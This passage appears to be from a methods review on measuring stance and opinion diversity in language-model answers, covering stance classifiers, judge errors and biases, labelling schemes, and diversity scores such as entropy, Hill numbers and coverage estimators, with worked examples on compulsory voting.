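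The second row shows the same problem as set A. A perfect classifier would probably find three classes in set A, although the answers all take one stance, because the answers about turnout and fairness each offer a reader something new.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes training language models with rewards for answers that were both good and different from each other. When a user asked where to shop for a leather wallet, a model trained this way twice recommended the company Bellroy, with a different rationale each time. The researchers describe the two answers as meaningfully distinct, and they are for a shopper who wants to know more about Bellroy, but both recommend the same shop.

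Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the labels from NoveltyBench, although they describe its task as deciding whether two answers are "semantically equivalent". They raised its input limit from 512 tokens to 8,192. The old limit is a serious problem for opinions because two 200-word answers already total about 512 tokens, so it could cut off a verdict in the last sentence of a longer answer.

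Their diversity score for an answer is the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun and the other two each differ from all the rest, the scores are 2/3, 2/3, 1 and 1. The average, 5/6, is the share of pairs that differ. If a stance judge replaced the classifier, the same formula would give the chance that two randomly chosen answers take different sides. Set A would then score 0 and set B would score 2/3.

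A classifier trained on one general notion of difference can also be poor at identifying differences of opinion. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) collected 105 pairs of answers by GPT-4o to seven kinds of request. Eleven people decided whether the answers in each pair were meaningfully different, and the researchers compared the majority judgment with several automatic measures. They also tried telling language-model judges which difference to look for, such as "different views or perspectives" for requests for advice or opinions.

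| Measure | Correlation with people, all pairs | Correlation with people, advice and opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Judges told what to look for | 0.90 to 0.94 | 1.00 |

The perfect score comes from only 15 pairs. A judge that was wrong on 18% of such pairs would still have a 5% chance of getting all 15 right. The pairs were also probably easy, because Jain and colleagues produced many of them by asking GPT-4o for answers that differed in the way the judges would look for. One example request in this category asks for a good Mother's Day gift, which doesn't involve taking a side. The result supports telling a judge exactly which difference matters, but it doesn't show how well a judge can tell whether two answers take the same side.

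When the target is fixed, labelling each answer is usually better than comparing pairs. Ten answers need only ten labels but form 45 pairs, and separate labels can't contradict each other in the way pairwise judgements can. Comparing pairs is more useful for open questions, such as how a country might raise turnout, where the researcher can't list the possible positions in advance.

### Extracting opinions before grouping them

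A long answer may contain many opinions, and a single label leaves out most of them. *More Is Not More* extracted and compared the opinions in language model simulations of interviews, group discussions and single replies. Comparing the raw texts would have mixed up differences in opinion with differences in format, since people in a group discussion say things like "I agree with your point".

A language model, DeepSeek v3.2, read each response and listed the statements in it that express a judgement, a stance or a value with which others could disagree. It left out facts, practical advice and hedging, and wrote each opinion as a sentence that makes sense on its own. For the voting example, the instruction might read:

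> The text below answers the question "Should voting be compulsory?" List every opinion in it that a reasonable person could reject. Write each one as a full sentence that makes sense without the question, and leave out plain facts. If the text reaches a verdict on compulsory voting, put the verdict first.

The study checked the extraction step in three ways.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| People judged 398 extracted opinions | 98.2% precision |
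| The same model extracted opinions from the same texts three times | Average overlap of 0.948 |
| A second model, Kimi K2.5, repeated the extraction for 20 of the 100 questions | Rank correlation of 0.986 |

The overlap is a Jaccard index, which divides the number of opinions that two lists share by the number that appear in either. The rank correlation shows that the two models put the simulation set-ups in almost the same order of diversity, but it doesn't show that they extracted the same opinions.

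These results are good, but precision only measures whether the extracted opinions are correct. An extractor could reach 98.2% precision while missing the sentence that gives an answer's verdict. It can also change a stance by leaving out a hedge, for example by turning "Voting should perhaps be compulsory" into "Voting should be compulsory".

Even perfect extraction may leave the verdict hard to find among the other opinions. The simplest set-up in *More Is Not More* produced 20 answers and an average of 338 opinions per question, or about 17 opinions per answer. If one of those 17 is the verdict and the rest are supporting judgements, a measure of how varied the opinions are will mostly reflect the supporting judgements. The sample instruction asks for the verdict first so that a researcher can analyse the verdicts separately.

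### Grouping the opinions

After extracting the opinions, *More Is Not More* turned each one into a vector with an OpenAI embedding model. Its main score was the mean cosine distance between pairs of vectors. It also counted groups of similar opinions. To form them, it put each opinion in its own group, then repeatedly merged the two groups with the highest average similarity until every pair of groups had an average similarity below 0.65.

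This step brings back the trouble embeddings have with disagreement. After extraction, "Voting should be compulsory" and "Voting should not be compulsory" are separate opinions, but an ordinary embedding model may well give them a similarity above 0.65, which would put them in one group. Extraction might even make this worse, because short statements about the same proposal share most of their words and lack the surrounding text that could have helped tell them apart.

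Two other embedding models ordered the set-ups similarly (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.96). But one of them, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, retrieved arguments for the wrong side about 40% of the time in the tests by Sparacino and colleagues, so this agreement can't rule out an error that the embedding models share.

Language models can do the grouping instead. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark based on public comments on proposed US regulations, had a language model extract the framings, or types of argument, that people used. In one example, it grouped 80 framings into 13. A grouping prompt can tell the model to put opposite opinions in different groups, a rule that an ordinary distance threshold cannot include.

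Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) introduced the PluralEval framework in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. They extracted opinions from Reddit comments, grouped them into clusters, and had a language model judge which clusters a response expressed. In a human evaluation, people preferred PluralEval's clusters to those of another language-model method 65.5% of the time.

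When reviewers asked how reliable the matching judge was, Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of its decisions, half of them matches. The people and the judge agreed 80% of the time. In most of the errors, the judge was too lenient and accepted a subtly different opinion on the same topic. The researchers replied that this doesn't affect their comparisons because the leniency applies to every model they tested, but that is true only if all the models benefit from it equally. A model or sampler that produces vaguer answers would probably get more undeserved matches.

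*PERSPECTRA* (2026) tests whether language models can match opinions, judge which side a mixed discussion favours overall, and count the viewpoints in a whole text. The models tended to count too many viewpoints. Some of the test material is noisy because it includes loosely related Reddit comments, but the result is a reason to count labels or groups instead of asking a model for a total.

### How finely should stances be divided?

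A reviewer of PluralEval asked whether "morally right" and "socially acceptable according to norms" are two viewpoints or the same one in different words. No accuracy test can settle this, because the answer depends on how fine a distinction the researcher needs.

The simplest useful scheme labels each answer as for, against or neutral. Graded scales divide each side further, but they don't all measure the same thing. IssueBench grades how one-sided a text is, while the scale used by Kim and colleagues grades how strongly it supports or opposes the proposition. A one-sided answer can still support or oppose the proposition only weakly.

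More detailed schemes give each answer a separate stance on each of several concepts. Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026), in *How Different, or Different How?*, compared this approach with a single five-point score, using 364 views on whether animal hunting should be allowed. In their example, two views score 2 and a user scores 3, so both are equally far from the user on that scale, although they disagree with the user about different aspects of hunting.

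The detailed version records a stance of for, neutral or against on each of five concepts, including "hunter" and "outdoor activity". That allows $3^5 = 243$ combinations, of which 35 occurred in the material. The researchers chose the five concepts from a list of 100 by how much stances on them varied, how often those stances were not neutral, and how well the concepts separated the two sides of the debate. Grouping views by these five concepts gave nearly the same result as using all 100.

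Tarvirdians and colleagues then built a dialogue system that showed each of 63 people five views on hunting. The views covered an average of 11.0 of the 15 possible pairs of concept and stance when the system used the single five-point score, and 13.7 when it used the concepts. So the five-point score misses differences in the texts. But people did not clearly benefit from the greater variety. They tried to recall one view's stance on each concept, which they would get right 33.3% of the time by guessing. They were right 48.7% of the time when the system used the concepts and 43.9% when it used the single score, a difference well within the margin of error.

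The next table shows how much the labels for Set A's four answers depend on this choice. It gives each answer's label on three concepts, with the answer read as a reply to "Should voting be compulsory?"

| Answer in set A | Legal duty to vote | High turnout | Fairness of compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, everyone ought to vote. | For | Neutral | Neutral |
| Turnout matters, so require it. | For | For | Neutral |
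| Compulsory voting is fair. | For | Neutral | For |
| The law should oblige citizens to cast ballots. | For | Neutral | Neutral |

The first and last answers have the same labels, so the four answers have three different combinations of labels, with shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter. The entropy is 1.5 bits and the effective number of stances is 2.8. Adding "moral duty to vote" as a fourth concept would separate the first answer from the last and raise the effective number to 4.

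| Scheme | Effective stances in set A | Effective stances in set B |
|---|---|---|
| For, against or neutral | 1 | 2 |
| Five grades of one-sidedness | 1 | 2 |
| Five grades of strength | 2 | 2 |
| Three concepts | 2.8 | 2 |
| Four concepts | 4 | 2 |

The figure for strength applies if a judge rates the two answers that call for a law ("require it" and "The law should oblige") as strong support and the other two as weak support. Another judge could reasonably disagree, which is a drawback of grading strength in such short answers.

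Set B is more diverse than set A under the first two schemes and less diverse under the last two. Each result is correct for its scheme. Turnout and fairness are reasons for compulsory voting, so a scheme that treats them as separate concepts counts a difference in reasons as a difference in stance. With enough concepts, almost every answer would have its own combination, and the score would be little better than a count of distinct texts.

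A researcher therefore needs to choose the scheme before looking at the answers and use the same one for every sampler. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* notes that predefined stances work well when the important dimensions of variation are known in advance. They suit a yes-or-no question about compulsory voting, where one axis is enough to show whether the model changes sides. If the aim is to find out which objections a model raises, several concepts are more informative.

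Researchers can also label finely and merge the labels afterwards, as Röttger and colleagues did when they combined "only" with "mostly". Merging never raises the entropy, so researchers can see how much of a difference between two samplers remains with the coarsest labels. If the difference disappears when the only labels are for, against and neutral, the samplers differed in the strength of the answers or in the reasons given, not in how often the model changed sides.

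## Which answers do stance classifiers get wrong?

Even with only three labels, a judge has to decide where neutral ends and a stance begins. The best current models rarely mistake support for opposition, but their labels differ from human labels much more often on whether a text takes a side.

### Neutral, hedged and balanced answers

"Compulsory voting raises turnout, though many people see it as an intrusion" could come from a neutral observer or a mild opponent. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) counted this kind of confusion separately from confusion between support and opposition. They tested five systems on ZS-CSD, a set of 2,584 Chinese conversations, asking each system to label the last speaker's stance on a target. Four were general-purpose language models with extended reasoning switched off. The fifth, Jev, is a specialised model that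 picks from a fixed list of options.

| System | Support confused with opposition | Neutral confused with either side | Share of errors involving neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 35 | 620 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 101 | 609 | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 275 | 803 | 74% |
| Jev | 373 | 702 | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 462 | 711 | 61% |

GPT-5.6 confused the two sides with each other in only 1.4% of the conversations, but it confused neutral with one of the sides in 24%. The errors involving neutral still matter for measuring diversity, because stance entropy doesn't depend on how far apart two labels are.

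Whether neutral is the hardest label depends on the dataset. On VAST, a set of English texts paired with targets, all five systems had their highest F1 score on neutral. GPT-5.6 scored 0.82 on neutral, 0.78 on opposition and 0.74 on support. On ZS-CSD, it scored 0.59 on neutral and about 0.8 on both support and opposition.

The definition of neutral may explain part of this difference. In both datasets, the label covers texts unrelated to the target as well as texts that discuss it without taking a side. The unrelated texts should be easy to recognise, so a dataset with many of them would produce a high neutral score. Answers sampled from one prompt are nearly always about the target, so the neutral ones will mostly be texts that discuss it without taking a side, which are harder to classify.

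All five systems also did worse on ZS-CSD when the target was a full claim than when it was a noun phrase. GPT-5.6's macro F1 was 0.78 for noun phrases and 0.71 for claims. Li and colleagues suggest that claims are harder because they can contain negations and conditions. "Voting should be compulsory" is a claim, but a simpler one than many.

### How the instruction decides borderline cases

Some of these errors depend on how the researcher defines neutral. *POLITISKY24* (Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) collected posts from the social network Bluesky and labelled users' stances on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Three experts labelled a sample of users, and the researchers compared several language models' labels with theirs. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the experts 81.2% of the time. It recognised 91.4% of the cases of opposition and 75.7% of the cases of support, but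 only 66.8% of those the experts had labelled "neither".

However, the experts and the model had different instructions. The experts had to label any mixture of support and opposition "neither". The model's prompt reserved that label for users whose posts were balanced, and ruled it out for someone who combined real criticism with milder remarks. The model also had to answer "neither" if no post was relevant, and otherwise decide whether the user was for or against. The prompt's template for relevant posts offered only those two labels, although another line allowed all three. DeepSeek may have missed some of the "neither" cases because it followed its instructions.

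Suppose a model answers the voting question with "Compulsory voting would limit personal freedom and punish the poor. It might raise turnout a little." The answer contains strong criticism and faint praise, but no verdict.

| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Any mixture of support and opposition is "neither" | Neither |
| Strong criticism outweighs milder remarks | Against |
| Only an explicit verdict counts | Mixed |
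| Every viewpoint that the answer includes gets credit | Both for and against |

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train small models to present many perspectives within a single response. They test the models partly on OP-Bench, which scores how well a response covers different viewpoints. Ten answers that each explain both sides of compulsory voting without choosing one would score well on coverage. A judge that labels each answer's verdict would call all ten "mixed", so their stance entropy would be 0. The coverage score is useful to someone who wants each reader to see both sides, but it doesn't measure whether a model changes sides from one sample to the next.

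The instructions also have to offer a neutral label for the judge to use one reliably. In preliminary tests for *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), Radharapu, Revel and colleagues asked GPT-4o contested questions without mentioning a neutral option, and it often picked one of the two positions. They found that models were more likely to stay neutral when the prompt explicitly allowed it. GPT-4o was answering questions in these tests rather than labelling texts, but a judge given only "for" and "against" could well assign a side to balanced texts too.

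### Tone mistaken for position

Stance classifiers can confuse tone with stance, which is an old concern in stance detection. For example, "Election days with compulsory voting are cheerful and well attended" has a positive tone but takes no position on whether a country should require voting. In 2016, Mohammad and colleagues labelled tweets for both sentiment and stance, and found that a tweet's sentiment helped to predict its stance but was not enough by itself.

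Language models still label some neutral posts as taking a stance. DeepSeek labelled 19.2% of the "neither" cases in the Bluesky sample as support and about 14% as opposition. According to Rostami and colleagues, the false support labels typically occurred when a user quoted a candidate without comment or passed on good news about a campaign.

The method of selecting posts may have made both errors more common. For each user and candidate, a search retrieved the five posts that best matched support and the five that best matched opposition. The model could therefore receive only a neutral user's most partisan-sounding posts. A judge that reads one complete answer doesn't have this problem.

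Balanced sampled answers contain many sentences that describe an argument without endorsing it, such as "Supporters say that compulsory voting strengthens democracy." A judge that relied on favourable words would count these sentences as support. Instructing the judge to ignore views that an answer attributes to others without endorsing them can reduce this risk.

Irony reverses the tone more completely, as in "Nothing says freedom like a fine for staying at home". Faulty reasoning, especially about sarcasm and irony, was the largest cause of disagreement between DeepSeek and the experts, at 32.9% of the cases. Irony is probably less common in sampled answers unless the prompt asks for a humorous or combative style.

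### Short posts and long answers

Most of these tests use social media posts, which are much shorter than typical assistant answers. The Bluesky posts averaged 21 words, whereas a 200-word answer can concede objections and limit its support to national elections before giving a verdict. The IssueBench texts are closer to assistant answers because language models wrote them.

It is hard to tell how much a text's length alone affects the accuracy of stance classifiers. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) tested five older models on two sets of tweets about politicians and on longer posts from a debating website. GPT-3.5 had a weighted F1 score of 0.79 on one set of tweets, 0.70 on the other and 0.69 on the debate posts. Because the two sets of tweets differ almost as much as the first set and the debate posts, topic or label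 quality could explain the lower score on the debate posts just as well as length.

Context can also make labelling harder. On ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6's macro F1 was 0.80 for conversations with two turns and 0.68 for those with six or more. This may be because the classifier has to work out who is replying to whom, which isn't a problem when labelling a model's answer to a single question. The most useful check is therefore to test the classifier on hand-labelled answers from the same prompt and samplers that the researcher wants to compare, including balanced answers and answers that state their position only near the end.

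### The judge's own leanings

A stance judge may associate certain opinions with certain kinds of writer. "Voting should be compulsory" and "People should have to vote" take the same position, but the second is much easier to read. Dubreuil and colleagues measured readability with the Flesch formula, which uses the numbers of words, sentences and syllables:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

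Higher scores mean easier text. The first sentence has four words and eight syllables, so it scores about 34, in their "difficult" category. The second has five words and six syllables and scores about 100, which is "easy". The formula is crude for such short texts, but the example shows how much the score can change while the stance stays the same.

They then compared how often a model recognised the same stance in texts of different readability. The largest gap they mention was in posts about marijuana. Mistral 7B was up to 40 percentage points less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana when the posts used simple language. GPT-3.5 and Flan showed the same tendency. Averaged over all topics and both stances, the gaps were smaller, from 0.07 for Llama 3 8B to 0.20 for Falcon 7B.

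Dubreuil and colleagues attribute these gaps to stereotypes about authors. The gaps could also arise because simple and complex posts differ in how clearly they state their position. The marijuana data contained only 626 posts, about 180 of them against, so a few unclear posts could have a large effect. Dubreuil and colleagues also compared African American English with Standard American English and found very little bias, although their abstract describes a link between the African American dialect and perceived opposition to Trump.

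The readability result matters even though sampled answers have no human author to stereotype, because a sampler can change how complex the wording is. If one sampler produced longer words and sentences than another, a judge with this bias could label its answers differently even if the model took each side equally often under both samplers. A researcher can check for this bias by having a language model rewrite some answers in simpler and more complex language, then seeing whether the labels change.

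Judges can also be better at recognising one side than the other. In the Bluesky data, DeepSeek recognised opposition 91.4% of the time and support 75.7% of the time. All five systems tested by Li and colleagues also had higher F1 scores for opposition than for support on VAST, but GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Jev scored higher for support on ZS-CSD. Which side is easier to recognise therefore seems to depend on the texts.

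These comparisons don't test for political bias, because none of them separates left-wing from right-wing positions. For example, most of the Bluesky users opposed Trump, and the scores for the two candidates also reflect how many users took each position. A fairer test would compare error rates on matched texts that argue for left-wing and right-wing proposals with equal clarity.

A researcher can test a judge for bias toward a particular target by reversing the claim being judged. An answer that is for "voting should be compulsory" should be against "voting should be optional", and a balanced answer should stay balanced. If a judge labels the same balanced answer "against" both claims, the judge may be responding to the word "against" or to criticism in general. If it consistently labels balanced answers as favouring compulsory voting under both wordings, it may be biased toward that policy.

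Radharapu and colleagues studied a related preference using questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models answered the questions, with a neutral option available. They also acted as judges, comparing two answers of up to 100 words, one for each side. The models often stayed neutral when answering, especially on controversial and subjective topics, but as judges they usually chose one side rather than a tie.

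The preferences seem to come from the judge. When Radharapu and colleagues staged debates between models, each judge's neutrality stayed about the same whichever models were debating. On scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary tract infections, the judges tended to favor "no".

The results were more mixed when the models scored each answer separately. On controversial and subjective questions, the models were again less neutral when judging than in their own answers, but on ambiguous questions about language they were more neutral. They often gave equal scores when both sides were well argued.

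These judges rated the quality of answers, not their stance. A model that rates the arguments against compulsory voting more highly can still recognise an answer that clearly supports compulsory voting. The risk of mislabelling is probably greatest when an answer presents both sides without a verdict, because a judge that rates one side's arguments more highly may label the answer as taking that side. Asking the judge to quote the sentence that contains the verdict, or to use "mixed" if there isn't one, would make this mistake easier to detect.

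### Answers that list several options

Some answers list several positions without endorsing any of them, such as "You could argue that voting is a duty, that it is a right people may decline, or that the state should reward it." A program that extracts every position will count three in this answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers offering several options can dominate a diversity score. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 responses offered several metaphors. Counting every comparison in every response gave an effective number of 6.23, but counting only the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor gave 1.86. Of the 37 things to which the models compared time, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. Most of the apparent variety therefore came from the format of the answers, and five of the 15 models were mainly responsible.

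The same problem can arise with an open question about policy. Suppose nine of ten answers to "How should a country raise turnout?" recommend only compulsory voting, and the tenth lists compulsory voting and four other measures. The effective number of positions depends on how the researcher treats the list.

| Treatment of the list | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 1.00 |
| Give it a label of its own | 1.38 |
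| Divide its one vote equally among the five options | 1.48 |
| Count each option as a separate vote | 2.70 |

The last treatment gives one answer five votes and the other nine one vote each. It may suit a study of how many ideas a user would see. The first two are better for measuring how often a model changes its recommendation, as long as the researcher also reports how many answers were lists. Otherwise, a sampler that makes a model write lists more often could seem to produce more positions, even if the model recommended the same policy whenever it chose one.

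Models also make errors when they have to identify the items in a list. Fu and colleagues tested whether four small language models could match paraphrased perspectives to the originals, counting a trial as correct only if every match was right. With up to five paraphrases and at least five originals, average accuracy ranged from 61% to 95%. With three originals and three to five candidate sentences, it ranged from 7% to 60%. Scores were already low with three of each, so having more candidates than originals cannot fully explain the errors. Larger models may do better, but a judge that labels single positions well won't necessarily sort a list of them well.

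### Answers that can't be classified

An answer such as "The turnout compulsory because Sunday fairness of" has no discernible stance. If the only labels are for, against and neutral, a judge will probably label it neutral, as it would a careful account of both sides. The instructions Li and colleagues used explicitly put "too ambiguous" texts in the neutral category. A sampler that produced more nonsense would then appear to produce more neutral opinions.

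Changing the prompt can roughly double the share of answers that a judge fails to classify. When the prompt simply asked for a metaphor, the labelling model that Schaeffer and colleagues used could not assign 20% of the responses to a single core idea. That share rose to between 39% and 45% under two of the reworded prompts, one asking for startling imagery and the other telling the model to avoid the most obvious metaphor.

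The size of the apparent gain in diversity depended on whether responses without a label were counted. The most common idea's share fell from 39% to between 18% and 20% of all responses, but only from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses. Part of the first drop therefore came from the growing number of responses without a label.

High-temperature text could have a similar effect, but we can't tell from these metaphors, because the models generated all of them at temperature 1. The strongest reason to expect it is that Kuhn and colleagues found their entailment classifier had low accuracy at temperature 1.5. A stance judge may be more robust because it needs only one clear statement of a position, but researchers should test it on answers from the highest temperature in their study.

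Judges also sometimes fail to return a usable label for a readable text. Dubreuil and colleagues told their models to reply only "favor" or "against". On one set of tweets about politicians, GPT-3.5 failed to follow this instruction in 0.04% of cases, Mistral 7B in 22% and Llama 3 8B in 61%. They calculated the F1 scores only from the remaining replies, so Llama's score of 0.71 leaves out most of the tweets.

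Leaving out unlabelled answers is safe only if they take each side about as often as labelled answers do. They may not, because an answer that argues for an unusual position may also use unusual wording. A researcher should label these answers "unclear" and report their share for every sampler and temperature. If the share is similar for two samplers, it is less likely to explain a difference in their stance entropy.

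### When people disagree too

People who disagree strongly about compulsory voting can still agree on which side an answer takes. They may disagree about the label when a text says something like "I hate compulsory voting, but I would vote for it to keep extremists out." The writer dislikes the law in principle but supports it in practice, so whether the text counts as "for" depends on whether stance means an attitude or a choice.

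The Bluesky data contain a very similar case. One user said they hated Harris but planned to vote for her because they expected her government to be easier to deal with than Trump's. DeepSeek labelled this as support, while the human label was "neither". Rostami and colleagues attribute 24.6% of the disagreements between the model and the experts to texts like this one, which allow more than one reasonable interpretation. Since the two disagreed on 18.8% of all labels, disagreements over such texts make up nearly 5% of all labels.

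By comparison, the two people who labelled the IssueBench texts disagreed on only 2.8% of them. Although one figure compares a model with people and the other compares people with each other, they suggest that stance labels have no fixed rate of ambiguity. The IssueBench researchers had detailed definitions and labelled single texts, while the Bluesky experts had to summarise a user's whole history, which could contain changes of mind.

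When accuracy is measured against a single human label, a classifier is marked wrong for choosing a different label, even if that label is just as defensible. To find these cases, a researcher can have several people label the same answers independently and keep all their labels rather than only the majority label. If three people choose "for" and two choose "mixed", a classifier that picks "mixed" has made a much less serious error than one that picks "against".

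Running the same judge several times is a poor substitute for asking several people. Radharapu and colleagues compared repeated model judgements with the spread of human answers on moral, causal and linguistic questions that divided people. The judges with the most consistent verdicts were the furthest from the human distribution. A judge may therefore give a hedged answer the same label five times out of five when people would split three to two.

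## How do labels become a diversity score, and how large is its error?

Suppose 90% of the answers a model could give to "Should voting be compulsory?" are for the proposal, 8% are mixed and 2% are against. Several formulas turn these shares into a score, and they differ widely in how much the 2% counts. In practice, a researcher has only a small sample of answers, labeled by an imperfect judge. The sample may miss a rare stance, and labeling errors may add a stance that no answer takes.

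### One distribution, several scores

The simplest score is the number of stances, here 3. It gives a stance held in 2% of answers as much weight as one held in 90%. The entropy of the shares is 0.54 bits, which is an effective number of 1.46. Both the count and this effective number belong to a family known as Hill numbers:

$$D_q = \Bigl(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)}$$

A higher order $q$ gives common stances more weight. At $q = 0$, every stance that occurs adds 1 to the sum, so the result is the number of stances. The formula is undefined at $q = 1$, but as $q$ approaches 1, the result approaches the effective number from Shannon entropy. At $q = 2$, the result is 1 divided by the probability that two randomly drawn answers take the same stance. As $q$ grows, the result approaches 1 divided by the most common stance's share.

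The table shows what happens if a stricter sampler removes the 2% of opposing answers and the model supports the proposal instead.

| Score | 90%, 8%, 2% | 92%, 8% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stances ($q = 0$) | 3 | 2 | −33% |
| Entropy | 0.54 bits | 0.40 bits | −26% |
| Effective number, $q = 1$ | 1.46 | 1.32 | −9% |
| Effective number, $q = 2$ | 1.22 | 1.17 | −4% |
| Effective number, $q = \infty$ | 1.11 | 1.09 | −2% |

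Entropy and the effective number at $q = 1$ contain the same information, but entropy seems more sensitive. When all the answers agree, entropy is 0 and the effective number is 1, so the same change is a larger percentage of the entropy.

The scores can move in opposite directions. If the shares changed to 80% for and 20% mixed, the number of stances would fall from 3 to 2, but the effective number would rise to 1.65 at $q = 1$ and 1.47 at $q = 2$. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) found this pattern in word use after repeatedly training GPT-2 on its own output. After nine rounds with untruncated sampling at temperature 1, texts of 13,000 words contained 24% fewer distinct words. But the most common words had become less dominant, so the entropy of order 2 was 0.91 bits higher and the effective number of words was nearly twice as large.

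Estève and colleagues report that, after decades of competing measures, ecologists have increasingly settled on Hill numbers, and that some recommend plotting the score for many values of $q$. With only three labels, it is easier to publish each label's share, and readers can then calculate any of these scores.

### When opposite stances count as further apart

None of the scores above would change if 8% of the answers were against and 2% were mixed, although more answers would then oppose the proposal. Leti's index, which *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement* (2019) uses to measure how far raters disagree, takes the order of the labels into account. With $K$ labels in order, from "against" through "mixed" to "for", let $F_k$ be the share of answers at or below label $k$. The index is

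$$L = 2\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} F_k\,(1 - F_k)$$

$L$ equals the average number of steps between two randomly drawn answers, with "against" and "for" two steps apart. In the original example, 2% of answers are "against" and 10% are either "against" or "mixed", so $L = 2(0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.10 \times 0.90) = 0.22$. Swapping the shares of "against" and "mixed" raises $L$ to 0.33. Changing the 2% from "against" to "for" instead lowers it by a third, from 0.22 to 0.15.

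The index is 0 when all the answers have the same label and highest when half are at each end of the scale. Dividing by that maximum gives a score from 0 to 1. On a scale with five grades, answers spread evenly across the grades score 0.8 and answers split evenly between the two extremes score 1. The effective number is 5 for the first set and 2 for the second, so the two scores rank the sets in opposite orders.

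Counting steps assumes every step is the same size, so going from "strongly for" to "weakly for" counts as much as going from "weakly for" to neutral. Refusals and unclear answers have no place on the scale, so the researcher has to report them separately.

Other ordinal measures serve different purposes. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) compares several of them on the roughly 4.6 million ways 100 people can spread over five positions. One of them, the Esteban–Ray measure, combines how strongly people identify with their own group and how far they are from other groups. It suits a researcher who wants to know whether answers form opposing camps, whereas Leti's index measures how far apart two answers typically are.

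### What a small sample misses

If 5% of a model's answers take a particular stance, the probability that none of ten independent answers takes it is $0.95^{10} = 0.60$. With 50 answers, it is 0.08.

| Share of answers with the stance | Absent from 10 answers | Absent from 50 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 149 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.08 | 59 |
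| 8% | 0.43 | 0.02 | 36 |

Entropy estimated from a small sample is also too low on average. Suppose a model answers for and against equally often, so the true entropy is 1 bit. If we sample two answers, they agree half the time, which gives an entropy of 0, and differ half the time, which gives 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits. For the shares of 90%, 8% and 2%, the true entropy is 0.54 bits, but samples of ten answers give 0.41 bits on average and samples of 50 give about 0.51.

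Giving every sampler the same number of answers doesn't fully remove this bias from a comparison. When all the stances are reasonably common, the shortfall is about $(K-1)/(2n)$ in natural-log units, for $K$ stances and $n$ answers. The score of a sampler that produces more stances is therefore usually underestimated by more.

The Miller–Madow correction adds this shortfall back, using the number of stances $k$ that actually appeared in the sample:

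$$\hat H_{\text{MM}} = \hat H + \frac{k-1}{2n}$$

Dividing the added term by 0.693 converts it to bits. If nine of ten answers are supportive and one is mixed, the simple estimate is 0.47 bits and the correction adds 0.07, which happens to give the true value of 0.54. But 35% of samples of ten would contain only supportive answers, and the correction adds nothing to those. On average over samples of ten, it raises the estimate from 0.41 to only 0.46 bits.

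Scores based on pairs avoid this problem. Srivastava notes that the share of matching pairs in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the probability that two random draws match. Nine answers in favor and one mixed answer form 45 pairs, of which 36 (80%) match. The true probability is 82%, and the estimates average exactly that over many samples, even when each sample has few answers. The average number of steps across all pairs of answers in the sample is also unbiased. Pair scores are therefore a good choice for ten answers per question, although a rare stance has little effect on them. Converting the match rate into an effective number brings back some bias.

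### Comparing unequal samples

A set of 100 answers will usually contain more stances than a set of ten from the same model. Rarefaction makes such sets comparable by drawing many random subsamples of the smaller size from the larger set and averaging their scores. For example, a set of 100 answers with 90 for, 8 mixed and 2 against contains three stances, but random subsamples of ten contain 1.77 on average.

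Wright and colleagues argue that equal numbers can still be misleading when there are many rare categories. A sample of 1,000 claims may include nearly everything a repetitive model has to offer but only part of a varied model's range, which makes the two look more alike than they are. They therefore compare samples with equal coverage, which is the estimated probability that another claim would fall into a group already seen. If $f_1$ groups have appeared once and $f_2$ have appeared twice among $n$ claims, the estimate is

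$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}\cdot\frac{(n-1)f_1}{(n-1)f_1 + 2f_2}$$

If a sample of 50 claims has six groups that appear once and three that appear twice, its coverage is 88%. If another model's sample had 98% coverage, Wright and colleagues would shrink it until its coverage also fell to 88%.

For three fixed stance labels, using equal numbers of answers is usually enough. Coverage matters more for extracted opinions and entailment clusters, where there can be many rare groups and there is no complete list of them.

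### Estimating groups that never appeared

Some estimators use the groups in a sample to work out how many it missed. McCabe and colleagues start with the Good–Turing estimate, according to which the probability that the next answer belongs to a new group is about $f_1/n$. They turn this into an estimate of the total number of groups:

$$\hat S = \frac{k\,n}{n - f_1}$$

Suppose ten answers form four groups, with five, three, one and one members. Two groups appear only once, so the estimate is $4 \times 10/8 = 5$ groups, one more than the sample contains. This calculation assumes that the share of groups already found equals the share of probability they cover. Missing groups tend to be rare, so there may well be more than one.

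The formula fails when every answer forms its own group, because the denominator is then zero. In that case, McCabe and colleagues use a second estimate, computed from the entailment probabilities between all the answers. Otherwise they use the larger of the two estimates. They then use the estimated number of groups to adjust the entropy.

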